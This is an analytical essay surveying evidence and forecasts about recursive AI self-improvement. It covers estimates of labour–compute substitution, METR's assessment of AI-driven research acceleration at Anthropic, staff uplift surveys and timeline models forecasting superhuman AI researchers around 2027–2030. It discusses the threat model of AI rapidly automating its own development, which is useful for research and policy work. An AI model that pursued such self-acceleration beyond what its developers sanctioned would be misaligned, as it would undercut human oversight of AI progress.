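Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily swap one for the other should respond by buying far more compute per employee, so they compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which means labour and compute are good substitutes and an explosion is possible.

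The second specification counts experiments instead of raw compute. As the leading models grow, a nearly full-scale experiment needs more compute, and its cost has risen faster than wages. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

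So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and they warn that this amounts to holding the number of frontier experiments constant. If that number never changes, the data can't show much about how companies traded researchers against experiments. The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently, although they call the result qualitatively similar.

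Whitfill and Wu argue that better software does not remove the limit, because better algorithms improve the frontier model in the same proportion, so the laboratory can run no more experiments near the frontier than before. If experiments instead stayed the same size, doubling efficiency would double both the number of researchers and the number of experiments, and labour's weight would no longer matter.

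The remaining question, which Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* identifies as a crux, is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If they do, a million researchers with less than a chip each could still achieve a lot. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past gains grew with scale, which is a reason to doubt that small-model improvements carry over. But researchers already predict the loss of large models from much smaller ones, and automated researchers may get better at such predictions or look for methods that need less testing. Epoch AI adds that past analyses used rates of software progress that were too low, which made an explosion look too unlikely, and ignored scale-dependent methods, which made it look too likely. Epoch AI does not know which error is larger.

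The most recent evidence counts against a low ceiling. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research without running short of compute, which rules out the strongest bottleneck views held by some economists. A σ of 0.5 with equal weights would be hard to reconcile with that doubling. But Davidson always thought a later bottleneck more plausible than an immediate one, and a doubling is weak evidence about whether progress would stall at ten or thirty times the old pace.

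Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment to test whether AI research can speed itself up. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare the algorithms they find, then test how many of those algorithms still help in much larger training runs. Few organisations have enough compute for the second step.

### Retraining and other delays

When an AI system doing research discovers a better training method, developers still have to train the next model before the discovery yields a smarter AI, and Chan and colleagues note that the longest runs can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that algorithmic improvements have historically made both training runs and experiments more efficient, so the delays could keep shrinking. However, a laboratory that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in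 the same time, but it cannot use the whole gain for both. Developers can also improve an existing model through later training stages instead of training a new one.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines the time needed to go once around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. It uses the example of a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, in which digital researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, no matter how large the improvement in each round.

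Nobody expects that to happen with real training runs. If every round in Solomonoff's example took at least three months, the speed would never become infinite. Instead, after 45 months it would keep doubling every three months. Retraining time therefore limits how fast the loop can eventually run, but even with a three-month minimum, growth would rise from about 1.4-fold a year at the start to 16-fold a year.

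### What counts as a takeoff

Some disagreement about self-improving AI is about terminology. The phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Tom Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) found that writers have since coined many more terms, most of which never caught on. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Cunningham explain that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI capability to AI research, which already exists, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for research without people. They prefer to ask whether acceleration is self-sustaining, and say they cannot rule out rapid, extended acceleration.

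A takeoff speed is only meaningful if the forecaster specifies the capability levels at which takeoff starts and ends. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses a series of milestones. An automated coder can replace a project's whole coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher can also match the best human's research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional.

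The same takeoff will always look slower if it is measured from the automated coder rather than from the superhuman researcher. In the model's simulations, the step from superhuman researcher to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes the feedback stalls until the project gets more compute. Barnett used "takeoff" more loosely, to describe whether the economy ramps up gradually or advanced AI arrives with little warning. An intelligence explosion inside one company could move quickly through the model's milestones and still leave the economy almost unchanged for some time.

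### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed these questions in November 2026 in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil described a software-only singularity as a feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed stock of real data, giving perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of this in the next three years at 10% to 20%, arguing that the evidence does not support a higher figure. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, considering full automation of AI research in 2027 slightly more likely than not and expecting progress to accelerate a lot afterwards.

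Erdil's caution fits the evidence on the production function well. A loop that lasts for many orders of magnitude needs ak/b to stay above 1, and nobody has shown that it is above 1 even at the start. Kokotajlo can answer that the estimates don't show it to be below 1 either, and that a fading loop could still produce years of progress in months if it began with a large enough jump in labour. They also disagree about when the first premise will come true, though Erdil's view on that has changed a lot since a 2025 interview with Patel, in which Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discussed why AGI would take another three decades.

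## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree partly about how soon AI will be able to do all of AI research, so it would help to know how much AI speeds up that research today. Published figures for 2026 range from 1.04x to 12x. Much of that spread comes from people measuring different things.

Consider a researcher who used to spend 10 hours on coding and 10 hours on thinking, reading and meetings. An AI model now writes 90% of the code and cuts coding time to 2 hours. The other work still takes 10 hours.

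| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | Fraction of the code that AI writes | 90% |
| Task speed-up | Time a task takes without AI, divided by time with it | 5× |
| Labour uplift | Factor by which AI speeds up all of the researcher's work | 1.67× |
| AI-driven acceleration | Factor by which AI speeds up overall AI progress | 1.17× |

The labour uplift is 20 hours divided by 12, or about 1.67. If labour and experiments have equal weight in the research production function, algorithms improve √1.67, or about 1.29, times as fast. If algorithms previously supplied 60% of the growth in effective compute, overall progress speeds up by 60% of the extra 29%, or about 17%. AI can therefore write 90% of a company's code while making its progress only about 17% faster.

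### Trials with developers

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment, in which 16 experienced open-source developers were allowed to use AI tools on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, according to the METR summary that 3Blue1Brown quotes. They had expected to take 24% less time, and experts had forecast 38% to 39% less. Taking 19% longer is a task speed-up of 0.84.

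*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a second trial, which METR started in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. This time METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but the researchers consider the result unreliable and probably too low. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and these are presumably the people who gain most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Task times were also hard to measure when a developer ran several AI agents at once.

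Randomisation is still the best way to find out whether AI caused a speed-up. But the first problem will get worse as AI improves, because every task in the comparison group will require more extra effort. The trials also measured task speed-up on open-source software, so even a perfect trial of this kind would not measure the labour uplift inside an AI company.

### Staff surveys

Surveys are a much cheaper way to measure the speedup. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and, separately, how much more useful work they now produce (value). The two differ when AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, which is a large gain in speed but adds little value if the project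 hardly needed a dashboard.

The median answer for speed was 3 times. For value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR considers value closer to what matters for AI progress, and suspects that Anthropic's staff answer with speed in mind.

Even the value figures may be too high. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may be quite unrepresentative.

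Anthropic's surveys have had more basic problems. The company surveyed fewer than 20 people for two of its Opus models and polled 130 on Slack for Mythos. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on other evidence, METR still agreed with the report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

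The reported gains grew quickly. Anthropic's staff estimated the uplift from Mythos at about 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make Anthropic indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. By November 2026, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 times.

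### Anthropic's own measures

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2024, though the company said this overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. In May, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months.

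In one test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These figures measure how good the finished code is, so they don't mean that researchers work 52 times as fast, or that Anthropic's real training code, which engineers have already optimised, could be sped up as much.

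Anthropic's measures from September 2026 track the share of its research that AI performs, which is closer to the question than a count of code. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But a share of research has the same weakness as a share of code. If AI makes it easier to run studies that nobody would have bothered with before, its share rises even when people do as much research as they used to.

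Anthropic's public estimates of overall acceleration were cautious at first and then rose. In April 2026, it put the effect well short of a doubling. According to Benzinga (2026), its August risk report described research as significantly faster than without AI, though not yet twice as fast, and Anthropic was less confident in this because its task-based tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that with the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. The central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

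"Less than two" and "roughly two" describe 1.97 about equally well, but give readers different impressions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

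METR published the most thorough outside study so far in November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

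METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the improvement were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate.

The public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the AECI may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

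METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), and other causes added another 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them, but thought that something other than AI had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

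Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

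The redactions weaken the 80% estimate most, because Anthropic removed the reasons for it. Readers can dispute the index scores, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration, and METR has possible conflicts of interest. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the evaluation, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its compute between capabilities and safety.

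### Other explanations for the acceleration

The index scores may show a jump as well as a faster trend. The unreleased models that METR included make it hard to argue that Anthropic took a single step up with Mythos and then continued at its old pace, though Mowshowitz concedes that one could argue this from released models alone. But in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter who replotted the scores found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. If Mythos was simply an unusually big model, 1.63 is a better guide than 1.9 to how fast Anthropic will improve next year.

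*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that a pseudonymous blogger has kept since 2024, offers a more serious rival explanation. The frontier's roughly twofold speed-up in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend didn't change until late 2025, when it also steepened about twofold, so each company sped up once. Nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because they weren't good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist therefore asks why large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning shouldn't explain both accelerations, with Anthropic's coming a year later.

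This explanation fits several facts. The faster trend that Epoch AI found for reasoning models is steep enough to account for Anthropic's acceleration. METR doubts that AI caused the first part of that acceleration. METR also found a smaller acceleration when it counted all developers, as would happen if one company were catching up with a method that others already used.

The explanation does not account for what METR saw inside the company, and METR's staff had evidence about the causes that nostalgebraist lacks. It's reasonable to give their judgement more weight than an argument from public index scores, but also to put AI's share below 80% until someone publishes the reasons for that figure. More data would help, because a one-off change of method should leave Anthropic's index rising along a new straight line, while AI assistance that improves with every model should make it keep curving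 upwards.

The acceleration matters even if AI did not cause it. Davidson points out that if research labour did not increase much, each unit of research must be yielding more progress than forecasters had assumed, which also makes an intelligence explosion somewhat more likely.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's figure to estimate the labour uplift. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

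If AI doubled the growth of effective compute while training compute kept growing as before, the compute multipliers must have supplied all the extra growth, so they must be growing more than twice as fast. How much more depends on their share of growth beforehand:

r = 1 + (m − 1) / f

Here m is the AI-driven acceleration, f is the share of growth that used to come from compute multipliers, and r is how many times faster the multipliers now grow. With m = 2, r is 3 if f is a half and 2.5 if f is two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

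Next, Cotra assumes that labour and experiments have equal weight, as in the example at the start of this section. The pace of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so a pace 2 to 3 times as fast requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

The last adjustment is for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Allowing for several months of this faster progress, Cotra puts the current labour uplift at perhaps 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report. Cotra stresses that this would be like giving each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day, rather than nine colleagues, who would have to coordinate and would get in one another's way.

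The logic of the first step is sound, but the answer depends heavily on m and f. Here is the labour uplift it implies, before any adjustment for harder ideas:

| AI-driven acceleration (m) | f = 50% | f = 67% | f = 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 1.72 (80% of METR's 1.9) | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 1.32 (80% of METR's 1.4) | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The last column uses the share for algorithms implied by sixfold yearly progress and slow growth in training runs, which is roughly what Kaplan's disclosure suggests for Anthropic. The bottom row shows how much the required labour uplift changes if the right figure for the acceleration is 1.4 instead of 1.9. At 1.4, an uplift of 2 to 3 is enough.

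Equal weights are only a convenient guess. For r = 2.5, they give 6.3. Tadepalli uses a labour weight of 0.55, proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which lowers the result to 5.3. Ho and Whitfill's labour weight of about a third, based on spending, raises it to 15.6.

Cotra's calculation also assumes that compute for experiments stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli's objection to METR's 80% was that companies buy more compute for more productive researchers, and it applies here too. If Anthropic's experiment compute were twice what the old trend implied, the labour uplift needed would halve from 6.3 to 3.1. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but compute for experiments is a different quantity.

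The adjustment for ideas getting harder to find is the least certain step. If staff and compute are weighted equally, Ho and Whitfill's growth figures for OpenAI imply that research effort had to grow about 2.9-fold a year to keep progress steady. If algorithms improve twice as fast as before, the labour uplift must rise from 4 to 10 over five months to sustain that pace, which agrees with Cotra. If they improve 2.5 times as fast, it must rise from 6.3 to about 25 in the same time. An uplift of 25 is implausibly high, so either some other input also grew or AI has been driving the faster pace for less than five months.

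The match with the staff's answer of 12 adds little support. Surveys like this have overstated gains before, and these reports were informal.

### When coding is only half the job

Kwa's model starts from the code that Anthropic's staff produce and works forwards, without using the capability index at all. Kwa (2026) divides research into coding and everything else, and assumes pessimistically that AI helps only with the coding:

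research output = (code output)^s × (other output)^(1 − s)

Here s is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be a half. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. If their other output did not change, the labour uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

Coding and other work may be harder to swap for each other than this equation allows. A researcher who can code instantly still has to decide what to build. The elasticity of substitution σ measures this, as it did for labour and experiments. Changing σ barely affects Kwa's answer, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly:

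| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

When other work is the bottleneck (σ = 0.5), researchers shift their time away from coding, so coding must have become enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code. When coding can replace other work (σ = 2), they spend more time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The labour uplift is nearly the same in both cases. A complete bottleneck, in which extra code is useless without extra thinking, is inconsistent with these numbers, because the amount of code would then only double even if coding took no time.

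The weak point is the assumption that eight times as much code accomplishes eight times as much work. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they used AI. Dividing eight by a central estimate of 1.83 gives a real increase of 4.4-fold and an uplift of 2.1. METR's Nate Rush finds it plausible that AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same purpose and that about half the code has very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6. After considering such problems, Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

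These figures are well below Cotra's 10, partly because of timing. Code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. If it had doubled again by the autumn, Kwa's equation would give an uplift of 4, the bottom of Cotra's range before the adjustment for harder ideas.

Reaching a labour uplift of 10 through coding alone would take a hundred times as much code. If other work is the bottleneck, with σ at 0.5, even infinitely fast coding gives an uplift of only 4. So an uplift of 10 is possible only if AI also greatly speeds up how researchers choose, interpret and discuss experiments. With eight times as much code and σ at 1, the rest of the work would have to increase more than twelvefold to reach 10. Anthropic wrote in April that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgement. METR's finding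 about autonomous contributions suggests the same, though a model can help a researcher think without working alone.

The two approaches differ less on the acceleration itself. With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.8 makes algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast, and if algorithms supply two-thirds of growth, overall progress is about 1.5 times as fast. This estimate is for spring 2026, before Anthropic had its autumn models. It is within METR's range and not far below the roughly 1.7 that METR's guess attributes to AI. An AI-driven acceleration of 1.5 to 1.7 therefore seems better supported than a labour uplift of 10, which requires Cotra's further assumptions about experiments and about how much harder new ideas are to find.

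Anthropic could narrow the range with data it probably has. Kwa would like to know how much of the new code is padding and how researchers now divide their time, which would show whether work other than coding has become the bottleneck. METR suggests testing the value of AI tools directly by asking workers what payment they would accept to lose the tools for a month, then taking the tools away from some of them at random.

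## Models that combine the inputs into one forecast

To forecast when a capability will appear, forecasters have to combine estimates of compute growth, algorithmic progress and AI's help with research. They usually choose a threshold, the amount of effective compute at which they expect the capability to appear, and then project when effective compute will reach it.

Every input is uncertain, so forecasters use a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times. In each run, a computer draws a random value for every input from a range the forecaster finds plausible and records when effective compute crosses the threshold. The share of runs that cross the threshold by a given year is the forecast probability of crossing it by that year.

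Here is a tiny version with invented numbers. The best model today has 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, three thresholds are equally likely, and so are two growth rates:

| Threshold | Growth of 10× a year | Growth of 32× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 10^30 | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 10^32 | 5.0 years | 3.3 years |

Three of the six combinations cross the threshold within two years and five within three and a half, so the forecast is a 50% chance by the first date and 83% by the second. Nobody can measure the threshold until a system has crossed it, and successive models differ mainly in how they estimate it.

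### Guessing the threshold

The oldest guesses are based on the human brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train something like a brain. Cotra's report, known as biological anchors, used several reference points, or anchors. The lowest was what a human brain computes while growing up, about 10^24 operations, and the highest was what all animals' nervous systems computed over the course of evolution, about 10^41. The anchors in between were estimates for training a neural network of roughly brain size, which depend on how long the network has to act before it learns whether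 it did well. Cotra weighted the anchors and projected future spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to get a median date of around 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

The anchors have held up better than the projections. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the anchors fit AI's progress since 2020 well, though this rests partly on a subjective sense of how far AI has left to go. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a passage from that retrospective that attributes the error in the projections to algorithmic progress. Cotra came close on spending and on operations per dollar, but algorithms improved by 200% a year instead of the projected 30%, which over five years means 243-fold growth instead of less than fourfold. Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet study, and assumed slower progress than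 even they had measured.

The Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published at Epoch in 2023, does without the brain. It starts from pretraining loss. Some loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a person will write next. The avoidable remainder measures how much the model's predictions differ from real human writing, and it equals the evidence that an ideal judge gains from each token, on average, when trying to tell the two apart:

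tokens needed ≈ ln(odds) / avoidable loss

To reach odds of 9 to 1, the judge needs about 220 tokens (a long paragraph) if the avoidable loss is 0.01, and about 11,000 (a scientific paper) if it is 0.0002. If a model can write whole papers that a judge cannot distinguish from a scientist's, it can presumably do the intellectual work of writing them. Scaling laws then give the compute needed to reach the lower loss. Human judges are worse than ideal ones, so less compute may be enough.

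The method requires implausibly precise estimates. Forecasters have to estimate the unavoidable loss by extrapolation, and an error of 0.0002 could double the avoidable loss in the second case or reduce it to zero. The method also does not account for reinforcement learning, which is how o3 outscored GPT-4.5 despite a worse loss.

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, also from 2023, kept a brain-based threshold but allowed AI to speed up its own development. Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated two levels of effective compute, one at which AI can do 20% of the tasks and one at which it can do them all. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more tasks, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster. If the upper level is 10,000 times the lower one and effective compute grows tenfold a year without AI's help, crossing the gap takes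 four years without that help and less with it.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adding this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When forecasters update Davidson's model with the faster growth in compute and algorithms that actually occurred, the median moves earlier by about as much again, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch's GATE, released in 2025, also models the rest of the economy. In the model, automation raises output, and investors decide how much of that output to spend on chips and data centres based on the returns they expect. Forecasters can therefore use it to examine whether AI could pay for its own expansion, which they can't do with a fixed projection of spending. With median settings, GATE forecasts AGI in 2034, but its threshold is also based on the brain, so modelling the economy doesn't reduce the uncertainty about that threshold.

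### The AI 2027 timeline model

By 2025, forecasters could try to estimate the threshold from what AI systems were already doing. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. One of its supporting models extended METR's time horizon to the point at which AI becomes a "superhuman coder". Such a system would be as productive as a company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. With median settings, the model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling of the horizon took less time than the one before, and in September 2028 if every doubling took the same time.

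The best-known attack on this model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a physicist who blogs under the pseudonym titotal. In it, titotal wrote that a model should have "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data" before anyone bases decisions on it, and that this one had neither.

Much of the dispute is about the accelerating curve, which roughly two-fifths of the simulations used. Each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours. The curve reaches that level in 30 months from a two-hour horizon and in 35 months from a horizon of about two minutes. Starting with a horizon 64 times shorter therefore adds only five months, whereas it would add two years if every doubling took four months. Reducing the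 speedup from 10% to 5% per doubling adds about nine months to the forecast that starts at two hours. The results of these runs are therefore more sensitive to the assumed speedup, which has little data behind it, than to the abilities METR had measured in existing systems.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the modellers replied that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely and that they also used other evidence. In theory, the curve must bend eventually, because an AI able to do tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. But this argument for acceleration doesn't show that the bend has started or that 10% is the right amount.

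titotal declined to offer an alternative model, expecting that precise yearly forecasts would only entrench overconfidence, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The modellers did build another one. In January 2026 METR warned that it was still highly sensitive to how sharply horizons accelerate.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released this successor, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. With Eli Lifland's settings, the median run reached a superhuman coder in December 2031 instead of January 2027. About two of the five extra years came from assuming that AI assistance has less effect before AI can do all the coding. Slower projected growth in compute and staff, the inclusion of experiment compute, and revised parameters each added about one year.

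Some of these changes corrected mistakes. The old model had not properly allowed for ideas getting harder to find, and a bug exaggerated the speed-up from AI in the years before full coding automation. The modellers reported that such improvements had changed their views more than new data had. This supports titotal's argument, because a forecast that moves five years when the modellers revise the equations was not tightly constrained by evidence.

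The new model has two main milestones before superintelligence. An Automated Coder exists when the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second milestone also requires research taste as good as the best human's. Once AI does all the coding, further improvements in coding help less and less because compute for experiments becomes the limit. The time between the two milestones therefore depends largely on how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows.

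The modellers first used only METR's time horizon to set the Automated Coder threshold. They had to guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and Kokotajlo's guess fell by two-thirds within months. In December 2025, using a plain exponential instead of an accelerating curve would have moved Kokotajlo's date from 2029 to 2034.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods that August. One uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the forecaster guesses how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn and works out the corresponding capability. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company gives to its customers.

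The modellers' favourite method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the excess over 1:

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂( (U − 1) / (u − 1) )

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the time the uplift's excess over 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

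This formula is simple enough to test by changing one number at a time:

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, the low end of METR's second trial | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | 13 | September 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

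An advantage over time horizons is that the choice of target matters less here. The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, this means the excess over 1 doubled every two months. The modellers lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was above the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for other researchers' judgement. The doubling time is still right if staff always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, but it is too short if they have come to exaggerate more as enthusiasm for AI has grown.

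With Kokotajlo's settings, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods and they all relied on the same projection of effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the modellers may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

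Their final forecasts differed because the model leaves a lot of room for judgement. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, with an interval extending to October 2070. Lifland had added time for data shortages and for unknown mistakes in the model. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't cover cases where companies or governments choose to slow down.

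### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was already speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of this by November 2026 had been less than 4%. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029. In response to METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

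They used several methods, most of which are simple extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the research speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

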